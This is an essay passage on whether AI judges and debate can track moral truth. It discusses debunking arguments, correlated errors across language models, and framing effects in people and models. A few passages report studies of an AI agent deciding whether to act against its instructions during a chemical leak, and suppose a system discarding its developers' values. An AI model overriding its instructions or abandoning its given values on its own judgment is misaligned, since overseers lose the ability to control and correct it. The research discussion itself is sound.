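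Attitudes to animals are a possible example. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often (49%) than meat (28%), much as Western societies do, and more capable models were not consistently more critical. Whether the models were mistaken is a moral question. But Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, cite an argument by François Jaquet that people's speciesist beliefs come from tribal tendencies and are unjustified. If he is right, the models have acquired a bias that comes from human tribalism.

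The copying is not exact. Jotautaitė and colleagues also found tentative signs that models give more weight to an animal's mental capacities than to its species. Training can also add new errors. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), which found that models' answers favour inaction over action even more strongly than people's do. The models' answers were also biased towards one of the words "yes" and "no", while people's were not. So when an AI judge disagrees with people, the cause may be an error introduced by training.

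### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory limits what a debate can add. Let M be the moral facts, X all the human intuitions that the debaters and the judge learned from, and V the verdict. Suppose M is related to V only through X, so that anyone who knew all the intuitions would learn nothing more about the verdict from the moral facts. The data-processing inequality then states that

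I(M; V) ≤ I(M; X),

where I(M; V) measures how much learning the verdict reduces an observer's uncertainty about the moral facts. In plain words, if debaters and judge learn about moral facts only through human intuitions, the verdict carries no more information about those facts than the intuitions do. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it cannot recover a digit that left no trace in the picture.

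Take C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger, and suppose the only input is a single intuition. It favours C with probability 0.6 if C is true and 0.4 if C is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose Alice, who argues for C, wins 90% of debates when the intuition favours her and 20% when it doesn't. Her chance of winning is then

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 if C is true, and
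- 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 if C is false.

The ratio for her win is about 1.3. A better debate could raise it to at most 1.5, by ensuring that she never wins when the intuition is against her.

The inequality allows a verdict to carry more information than the judge's own intuition, because X includes the intuitions of everyone whose writing the debaters learned from. Arguments can also draw out what people's intuitions imply and bring in facts that the judge can check. The theorem doesn't determine how much the intuitions themselves reveal about moral facts, but if they reveal nothing, the verdict reveals nothing either.

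### What would a route around human intuition be?

A realist could deny that human intuitions are the only link between moral facts and verdicts. She would then have to describe some other feature of an AI system that makes it more likely to accept C if C is true than if C is false. It would have to be something like rational insight, or a third factor that shaped the system and also made the moral claims true. It couldn't be a sensor, because causally inert facts do not affect sensors.

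In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that superintelligent systems might be good at philosophy by default. This extends Nagel and Parfit's reply to the debunker to machines, whose general ability to reason might lead them to philosophical truths that nobody trained them to find. Bentham's Bulldog shares McKay's worry that a system reasoning from the wrong starting points could be consistent but wrong.

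Developers could try to find out by training a system on mathematics and science but no moral opinions, then asking it about duty. If it accepted C, it could not have copied the answer. But such a dataset would be hard to build, because moral assumptions run through ordinary language, in words such as "cruel" and "fair". Dale and Saad doubt that developers could remove even the premises of debunking arguments from a large dataset, because those premises are likely to appear in many places and forms. Moral assumptions would surely be harder to remove. A system trained without them might also be unable to interpret the word "duty".

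Alternatively, AI systems could develop norms of their own in a simulated society. They might come to return favours because those that did so earned more reward. But they would learn to return favours whether or not anyone really owes a favour in return, so a debunker could explain their norms by the rewards, as she explains ours by natural selection.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for larger panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is more likely than not to be right and the judges vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty (summarised in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). Votes are independent in this sense if, given the right answer, knowing one judge's vote doesn't help predict another's.

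With 101 judges and two possible answers, the majority is right when at least 51 judges are. If each is right with probability p, the probability of this is

P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so enlarging the panel makes it almost certain to be wrong. And if all 101 judges share the same errors, they always vote alike, and the panel is right exactly as often as one judge, whether that is 60% or 40%.

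The human judges in Carro and colleagues' main experiment were usually wrong before they read a debate. On questions like C, nobody knows whether judges are right more or less than half the time. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that judges of this kind are right 60% of the time on such questions, and a 30% chance that a common bias makes them right only 40% of the time. Suppose also that their accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is true. She should give one judge a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 of being right, so a verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For the majority verdict of a panel of 101, the probability is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.69, and the ratio is about 2.2. No panel size could raise the ratio above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, because adding judges doesn't reduce her uncertainty about the common bias. If she thought 60% and 40% equally likely,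 the ratio would be 1 for a panel of any size.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models' errors are far from independent, even on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing more accurate judges may not make a panel more independent.

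Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. In a debate, an AI judge could favour a false answer for the same reason.

Kohli measured how much a panel loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the right answer to each of 1,000 questions, Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

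k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the judges always err together). Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Comparable panels of people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes out of ten, although Kohli could only estimate this from pooled answers.

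Models can make the same error because a question has a tempting wrong answer, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that researchers must allow for this when they interpret agreement on errors. Shared errors weaken a panel whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

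### Do they agree about morality?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people answered 500 moral questions. Pairs drawn from three leading models gave the same answer 91.2% of the time on average, while the human participants agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. The models also gave more similar reasons. When asked which principles, such as harm or dishonesty, made an act wrong, two models' choices overlapped by 69% on average, compared with 42% for two people.

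In one case, a seller claims that he deserves a recommendation from his customer because he sold him a nice truck. All the human participants who considered this claim thought it reasonable, but all three leading models disagreed. If the models' errors are as closely related as Kohli's results suggest, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. But the people may be wrong too. There were only five of them, mostly from similar Central European backgrounds, and Machidon and colleagues do not treat the human majority as the moral truth. Without known correct answers, we can't tell whether high agreement comes from shared insight or shared error.

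There is some evidence that models vary in their moral judgements. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models give different weight to different kinds of moral concern, and that more capable models are further from the average American's judgements, though its author calls the results preliminary. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas and also found distinct patterns for each company. However, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that merely relabelling the options can change a model's answer, so such comparisons are uncertain.

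If the differences are real, a panel of models from several companies may provide more independent evidence than a single model. But the differences aren't evidence that any model reaches moral verdicts independently of human intuition. For example, a company that instructs its raters to reward caution would get a model that differs from the public and from its rivals.

### AI philosophers that grade their successors

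Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In one proposal from the essay, human philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophical skill, and developers use the grades to improve them. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders should reward good reasoning, whatever its conclusion.

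The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. It is easier to see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to equal him. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this advantage might disappear at some level, and a commenter on Forethought's site doubted that it exists at all.

The essay's more serious reservation is that excellent philosophers might reach different conclusions. Perhaps the ideal follower of Kant reasons as well as the ideal utilitarian. In the debate about distance, a grader could reward Alice for removing irrelevant differences between her cases, and Bob for retreating to a claim that is easier to defend. If both argue flawlessly, their grades don't settle whether C is true. If the grader then marks Bob down because his conclusion seems wrong, her intuition enters the grades and the next generation learns it. Later systems may draw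 better conclusions from the original intuitions, but by the data-processing inequality they can't add information about moral facts unless some generation gains access to those facts in another way.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already know philosophical truths they could not have learned through skill at argument alone, and that whatever made this possible may work for AI too. One example is that stars still exist after they move too far away for anyone to observe. But a commenter pointed out that people believe this because of physical theories that rest on many observations. Observations do not support beliefs about inert moral facts in that way. The debunker disputes that people know any such facts, so this reply will persuade only those who think the reliability challenge has an answer.

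### Shulman's plan

The essay's most promising proposal, in its author's view, comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three steps.

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles.
2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
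3. They put uncheckable questions, such as whether C is true, to the system that did best, and trust its answers.

Unlike the ladder, this plan draws on something besides human opinion, because experiments and events determine which system wins. They provide evidence about ways of reasoning. To infer C from that evidence, one must assume that the way of reasoning that works best in physics also works best in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this assumption may be false, and that even perfect reasoning might fail in ethics without the right starting intuitions.

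Two systems could reason identically except that one begins with the intuition that distance weakens duties and the other with the intuition that it doesn't. They would forecast elections and prove theorems equally well, so they would score the same on every test in the second step. The plan could work better against faults that affect reasoning in general. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it. That fault would also make forecasts worse, so the tests could detect it, and a system without it might give better answers about disasters that affect millions.

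Bentham's Bulldog thinks the plan gets about as close to assurance as anyone can. A commenter on Forethought's site disagreed, saying that people should also use careful reasoning to adjust for how uncheckable questions differ from checkable ones. Someone suggested adding test cases from philosophy where we are already confident of the answer. The commenter thought this was an improvement but said it leaves open how to decide which answers are right. In ethics, people would presumably decide by intuition, so a system that passed would share our confident moral judgements, including any mistaken ones.

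### When is convergence a sign of truth?

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes looking for convergence, because AI systems that were discovering the truth should come to agree. People could then trust them on the subjects where they do. But agreement on a claim C is evidence for C only if it is more likely when C is true than when C is false. Suppose ten systems have a 0.9 probability of all accepting C when it is true. If they learned from much the same text and the probability were 0.8 even when C is false, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If their common training didn't favour C and the probability were only 0.1 when C is false, the ratio would be 9.

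Convergence would therefore be stronger evidence between systems with different starting points. At the end of the essay, Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests using several very different methods and trusting them where their answers agree. The ladder and Shulman's plan are different methods, but if developers start both with models trained on the same human writing, they may lead to the same answer because the writers agreed.

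### Why debunking matters for AI values

Dale and Saad write about value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Developers often aim at human preferences. Dale and Saad argue that whatever target developers choose, they must deal with evolutionary debunking arguments, even if those arguments are unsound. The arguments can reasonably make people less confident about which values to give an AI system, and the system might change its own values after encountering them.

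Suppose an engineer has misleading evidence that evolution has made all human values deeply mistaken. Her values are in fact correct, but it still seems wrong for her to build them into a powerful system without further thought. Aiming at people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem, since people may prefer that AI systems take evidence about the origins of values into account. Aiming at the result of a fair vote doesn't avoid it either, because if people exclude digital minds from the vote only out of an evolved bias towards their own group, a debunking argument could undermine the exclusion.

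The practical difficulties are worse. A system that is never exposed to debunking arguments in training may abandon its values when it encounters them later. If developers teach it to accept all such arguments, it will soon lose the values they wanted. If they teach it to accept only some, it may generalise badly. For example, after learning to reject tribal prejudice, it might also stop giving special importance to friends and family. It could even debunk the values its developers gave it, on the grounds that people often influence others' values in ways unrelated to truth. Developers also have few examples of good responses to train it on, because the experts disagree.

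Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, since people can correct a delay more easily than a catastrophe. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their illustration, one copy of GPT-4 argues as a utilitarian, another as a believer in strict moral duties, and a third as a defender of common-sense morality. Dale and Saad give the copies made-up evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. They then ask whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against is enough to prevent it.

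This protection depends on the members not making the same mistake. If each would wrongly vote to kill 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would do so once in a thousand votes, compared with once in ten if they shared every error. Dale and Saad warn that members who debate before voting could fall into groupthink, and suggest having them reason and vote separately. But Kohli's nine models also answered separately, and their errors were still closely related.

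## What would a judge's intuitions have to track, and how could anyone check?

Judges who share an error will agree with one another, so a larger panel cannot reveal it. Researchers can also look at what an individual judge responds to. A shopkeeper who may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 has to read each customer's date of birth correctly and know the age limit. If she thinks the limit is 16, she can read every date correctly and still sell to 17-year-olds. Similarly, a moral judge can be wrong about the facts of a case or about what those facts imply, and the reliability challenge concerns the second kind of error.

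### Splitting an end-point judgement

Most end-point judgements in ethics combine a natural part with a bridge principle. The natural part describes what happens, such as who suffers, how much, and who agreed to what. The bridge principle links those facts to a moral conclusion. Suppose a judge decides that a surgeon wronged a patient. She may believe that the surgeon never mentioned the operation's risks (the natural part) and that operating on people without telling them the risks wrongs them (the bridge principle).

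Ordinary causes explain how the judge can be right that the surgeon didn't explain the risks. A nurse was in the room, the patient remembers the conversation, and the consent form is blank. If the surgeon had explained the risks, this evidence would have been different, and the judge would probably have noticed. But if moral facts have no effects, neither the nurse nor the form can show that this kind of silence wrongs a patient. A third factor might explain why people are right about a few bridge principles, such as "pain is bad", but it does not obviously help with contested ones.

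The debate about distance ended with the judge's intuition that the walker must save the drowning child and that a few extra metres are no excuse. It splits like this:

- **Natural part:** the child will drown without help, the float is sure to work at two metres and at twenty, and using it costs the walker her shoes either way.
- **Bridge principle:** when two rescues differ only in distance, the duty to carry them out is equally strong.

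The judge can hardly be wrong about the natural part, because Alice invented the case. At a real pond, the judge could check most of it by looking. The bridge principle is C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger, applied to a short distance. Alice had removed every factual difference that Bob could point to, so only the principle was left. Skilled debaters will often remove such differences, and the better they do it, the more the verdict depends on a judgement that ordinary causes do not explain.

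Some questions that sound natural are partly moral, such as whether a worker consented to a medical test. It is easy to find out whether he signed the form. But if he signed because his employer would otherwise have sacked him, people who agree about all of this may still disagree about whether he consented. They are using "consent" to mean the kind of agreement that makes the test permissible, so its meaning includes part of the bridge principle. A rough check is to ask whether two people could still disagree if they had a film of everything that happened and an honest diary from everyone involved. If they could, their disagreement is at least partly moral.

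### Which disputes turn on natural facts?

| Dispute | Natural part | Bridge principle | What the debaters disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two clinics should a donor support, if both treat the same disease? | How many patients each one cures | Curing more people is better | The natural part |
| Did a drug trial wrong its volunteers? | What the doctors told them and what they understood | It is wrong to enrol people who do not understand the risks | Mostly the natural part |
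| Should a farm give its hens more space? | How much the hens suffer, and what the space costs | How much a hen's suffering counts against the price of eggs | Both |
| Does distance weaken the duty to rescue? | Settled by the description of the case | Distance alone makes no difference | The bridge principle |

A debate about the two clinics could produce a useful verdict even if nobody answers the reliability challenge. Both debaters accept that curing more people is better, so the verdict depends on the clinics' records. An observer who shares that principle can conclude that the donor should support the winning clinic, and one who doubts that there are any moral facts still learns which clinic cures more people.

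The facts must also have left traces that the debaters can show the judge. Whether a dead man promised his house to his sister is a natural question, but a debate cannot settle it if no one else heard the promise.

People sometimes argue about facts when their real disagreement is about principle. In the debate about distance, the clinic's records ended the argument about wasted aid but did not change Bob's mind, because he thought distance mattered anyway. A protocol could reveal this early by requiring each debater to say what he would conclude if his opponent were right about all the facts. If Bob says he would still oppose C, the judge knows that the records cannot resolve the disagreement.

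### What tracking a bridge principle requires

A causally inert moral fact cannot affect the judge, but the natural features that make an act right or wrong can. The shopkeeper sees a printed date, not the legality of the sale, but she judges the legality correctly if she applies the right rule. In the same way, a judge's intuitions track a bridge principle if they respond to the features that make acts right or wrong, give each feature the weight it really has, and respond to nothing else. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes a similar requirement for AI systems, without assuming that any particular moral view is correct. A system's verdicts should stay the same while the morally relevant features do, and should respond when those features change.

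The weights matter as much as the features. Suppose, to simplify a great deal, that the strength of a duty to rescue is

a × (harm prevented) − b × (cost to the rescuer) − d × (distance).

Alice says that d, the weight the true moral rule gives to distance, is zero, and Bob says it is greater than zero. The judge's intuitions also follow a rule, which has its own weights and may include factors that don't belong in the true one, such as which case she heard first. Researchers can estimate her weights by changing one factor at a time and seeing how her answers change. But if they find that she gives distance no weight, they still need to know the true value of d to say whether she is right.

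The true weight of a few features should be zero on any moral view, so researchers can test a judge on them without taking sides. For example, neither Alice nor Bob thinks that the walker's duty depends on the order in which the judge hears two cases, or on whether somebody describes the rescue in metres or feet.

### What inconsistent answers prove

People disagree about which moral claims are true, so researchers have no general answer key for moral questions. But as Demaree-Cotton (2014) points out in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, someone who gives inconsistent answers must be wrong at least once.

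A judge's inconsistency limits how accurate she can be. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two equivalent versions, and gives opposite answers to the two versions of 20 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 answers are wrong and her accuracy is at most 90%. In general, if she contradicts herself on a fraction f of the questions, at least a fraction f/2 of her answers are wrong. If she is equally accurate whichever answer is right, a 90% limit on accuracy also means that the likelihood ratio of her verdicts on such questions is at most 0.9/0.1, or 9.

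The other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so her accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If she had never contradicted herself, it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. The shopkeeper who thinks the limit is 16 gives the same wrong answer about a 17-year-old however the customer is dressed and whoever is next in the queue. So inconsistency answers only half of Wei Dai's question about how to measure a judge's error rate ε, because it gives a lower bound on ε and the theory of debate requires an upper bound.

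The bound also assumes that each question has a right answer, the same one for both versions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cautions that if people could legitimately read two wordings differently, different responses are not evidence of failure. For example, in some experiments one version is about what "Jim" may do and the other is about what "you" may do. Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are equivalent, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

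### How much do wording and order change people's judgements?

Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for a change in people's answers caused by a morally irrelevant difference in presentation. Demaree-Cotton includes effects of order as well as wording. She reviews an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which participants rated three versions of a case where a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer was a stranger in one version, an acquaintance in another and a friend in the third. When the stranger came first, 88% of participants rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order decided the answer for about 22% of participants.

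For every suitable experiment she knew of, Demaree-Cotton calculated what share of answers would have been the same under the other wording or order. The average was about 80%, and the figures for individual effects ranged from 60% to 96%. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without support from other beliefs, and had given a 45% chance of error as an example of too high a risk. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably good enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it.

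However, the 80% is not an accuracy rate, since people who give the same answer twice may be wrong both times. It may also overstate how many people keep the same answer. If a change of order moves 30 people in 100 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the totals differ by only 20, although 40 people have changed their answers. Partly for this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers cannot measure framing effects properly by comparing different groups. They gave both versions to the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgements.

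Demaree-Cotton also notes that the experiments behind this average do not show whether framing affects everyone's answers a fifth of the time, or affects a fifth of people always and the rest never. The difference would matter to anyone choosing judges. Several influences may also act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing a judgement, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can be a problem even where verdicts are stable, because it changes how strong an intuition is.

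The largest review covers one type of framing, in which the same outcome is described as either a gain or a loss. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme is certain to save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Of the participants who read that 200 people "will be saved" under the certain programme, 72% favoured it, compared with 22% of those who read that 400 "will die".

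McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this kind, which had 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each group only one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 60% and 40% choosing an option if opinion is otherwise evenly divided. But journals are more likely to publish large effects, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%.

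McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, and criticise her for leaving out many studies. Yet their corrected effect is only about half as large as her average. The two reviews are hard to compare because most of her studies concern order effects, and she excluded experiments like the disease problem, arguing that choosing a programme differs from judging it morally. Nearly half of the effects in the later review come from the disease problem.

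### Professional philosophers

If training or careful thought removed these effects, the developers of a debate system could train their judges or tell them to slow down. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and also influenced which general principles the philosophers went on to accept. A debater who chooses which example the judge hears first might therefore influence the judge's principles as well as her view of the example.

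Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether expertise and reflection reduce bias. They gave 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees variants of the disease problem and of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

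None of this reduced the effects. On the first disease-type problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, did no better. The results for general principles were more mixed than in 2012, and order no longer changed how many philosophers accepted the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect.

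A gap of 47 points means that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording. If one programme is the right choice, then at least 23.5% of the answers were wrong. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone could reasonably think that either is permissible, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Even then, the philosophers' choices depended on the wording, which they would presumably not accept as a reason.

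The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two wordings differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem each person saw. Instead, people's second answers moved towards those others gave under the opposite wording, as if the first problem still influenced them.

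### Language models

Researchers can give a language model thousands of versions of a question, so the evidence about AI judges is more detailed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave altered versions to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

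Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than chance, since the models gave a different verdict on 4–13% of disputes when they were shown the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. If the retellings are equivalent, at least 12% of the verdicts were wrong, but a model might reasonably draw different conclusions about a narrator from how he tells his story. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained itself before giving its verdict, only 67.6% of verdicts matched. At least 16% must therefore have been wrong, because neither change affects who behaved badly.

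Libert and colleagues found larger effects when models had to act. In one simulation, an AI agent at an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers rewrote this and two other scenarios in five ways, keeping every relevant fact and figure, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Eight of the nine models had at least one scenario where how often they chose a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between two versions. The largest difference was 99 points. These are worst cases, and the scenarios deliberately allow for either choice, but no moral view could justify making the choice depend on the wording.

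Another check in the design needs no answer key. As the harm at stake rises and nothing else changes, a model may change its verdict at some point, but it should not change back. Most models passed. GPT-5.4 was an exception in a scenario about whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. It recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, then more often again at the highest price.

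More reasoning does not change models' verdicts much either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five families of models and found that switching on a model's reasoning mode changed between 1% and 9% of its verdicts. It changed the ethical theory the model cited more often than the verdict. The yes-or-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found in models is usually towards "no", so a model's advice can depend on whether the question is about acting or refraining. It is still unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

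### Consistency without accuracy

If developers can measure inconsistency, they can train it away. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows what may happen when training makes a model more consistent. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had a small model write competing arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model a better judge.

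The trained model was more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. The minimum error rate that this test can prove therefore fell from about 7% to about 3%. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%. The moral that an author gave a fable is an answer key that does not depend on the model, though it is not a moral fact in the realist's sense.

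The model also failed a different test of consistency. The researchers described everyday disputes from each side in turn, and the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often after training as before (44.0% and 45.3%). Testing for order effects would not have revealed this. A judge may pass one test and still fail another, and there is no complete list of the irrelevant things that might influence her.

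### Testing the judge on distance

For the debate about distance, researchers could let Bob speak first, or describe the walker as saving the child in one version and as letting the child drown in another. They could also ask about the child at two metres and the child at twenty metres separately, since Alice presented the two together and this may have affected the answer. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies in which people's moral rankings of two acts could reverse depending on whether they judged the acts separately or together. People rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged each act separately, but they reversed that ranking when they saw the two side by side.

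A reversal shows that one of the rankings is wrong, but not which one. Alice could say that the side-by-side comparison helps the judge see that eighteen metres is trivial, while Bob could say that it makes the judge ignore a difference she would otherwise be right to respond to.

Another test would vary where the judge lives. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the distance between the rescuer and the child matters, but neither thinks the judge's distance from the child does. Suppose a woman in Norway can save a child in Peru by pressing a button. Researchers could give judges in both countries this case and its reverse, with the woman in Peru and the child in Norway. If each group finds the duty stronger when the child is in its own country, the judges are responding to their own closeness to the child, which is a mistake on both debaters' views. If Peruvian judges find the duty stronger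 than Norwegian judges do in both cases, a cultural difference is more likely to be the explanation.

Researchers could also ask the judge again a month later. The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* proposes setting aside whether there is a real moral truth and studying whether arguments would lead everyone to the same values. One commenter replied that people who change their moral views after an argument often change back within days. If the judge accepts C after the debate and rejects it a month later without learning anything new, one of her answers is wrong. But if she and everyone else still accept it, a realist has to ask whether they have converged on the truth or on a shared mistake.

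A judge who passed all these tests would respond only to things that Alice or Bob considers relevant. But she could be consistent whether she gave distance no weight, as Alice does, or some weight, as Bob does.

### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins compared intuitions with Galileo's telescope. Some of Galileo's contemporaries doubted that the mountains he saw on the Moon and the moons he saw around Jupiter were really there. Part of the answer was to point the telescope at distant buildings and ships, which people could then inspect up close. Cummins argued that nobody can check philosophical intuitions this way without some other way of knowing the same facts. Anyone who had one, such as a well-supported theory of duty, would no longer need the intuitions.

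Ernest Sosa replied, much as Vavova does to debunkers, that nobody could meet such a demand even for eyesight or memory. A defender of Cummins can answer that we can at least check one sense against another. A stick looks bent in water, but we can feel that it is straight, and sight and touch work so differently that they are unlikely to share an error. The judge can check her intuition about the walker only against other intuitions, which may all have the same source.

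Alvin Goldman suggested a weaker requirement, under which people may trust a basic source of belief as long as they have no good evidence that it is unreliable. Framing effects are such evidence, so some intuitions would fail and others would pass. If the judge's intuition about the walker passes, she may be entitled to keep it. But as with Dogramaci's argument, that gives an undecided observer no reason to trust her verdict.

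Jonathan Weinberg thinks that whether we should trust a source depends on whether people can detect and correct its errors. They know, for example, that eyesight is poor in fog. Research on framing has begun to supply similar knowledge about moral intuitions. The order in which cases are presented affects judgements about diverting a trolley much more than judgements about pushing someone in front of it, so a judge could learn to be wary of her intuitions about diverting it. However, she can detect errors this way only if they show up as inconsistencies.

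A realist can also point out that nobody could travel to Jupiter to check Galileo's moons. His supporters had to assume that a telescope that showed distant ships accurately would do the same for the sky, even though many of his critics thought heavenly bodies were made of a different kind of matter. Perhaps people can likewise test a judge on easy moral cases and trust her on harder ones. But observers with other telescopes saw the same moons, and they could predict where the moons would be on later nights and then look. No observation would contradict a mistaken intuition about duty in that way.

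The easy cases also cannot show whether a judge gives distance the right weight, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about. Both agree that the walker must save a child two metres away, that she need not die in the attempt, and that it would be wrong to push the child in. A judge could get every such case right whether or not she thought that duties weaken with distance. To test her view of distance, researchers would need a case that Alice and Bob answer differently, and they would have to know already which of them was right.
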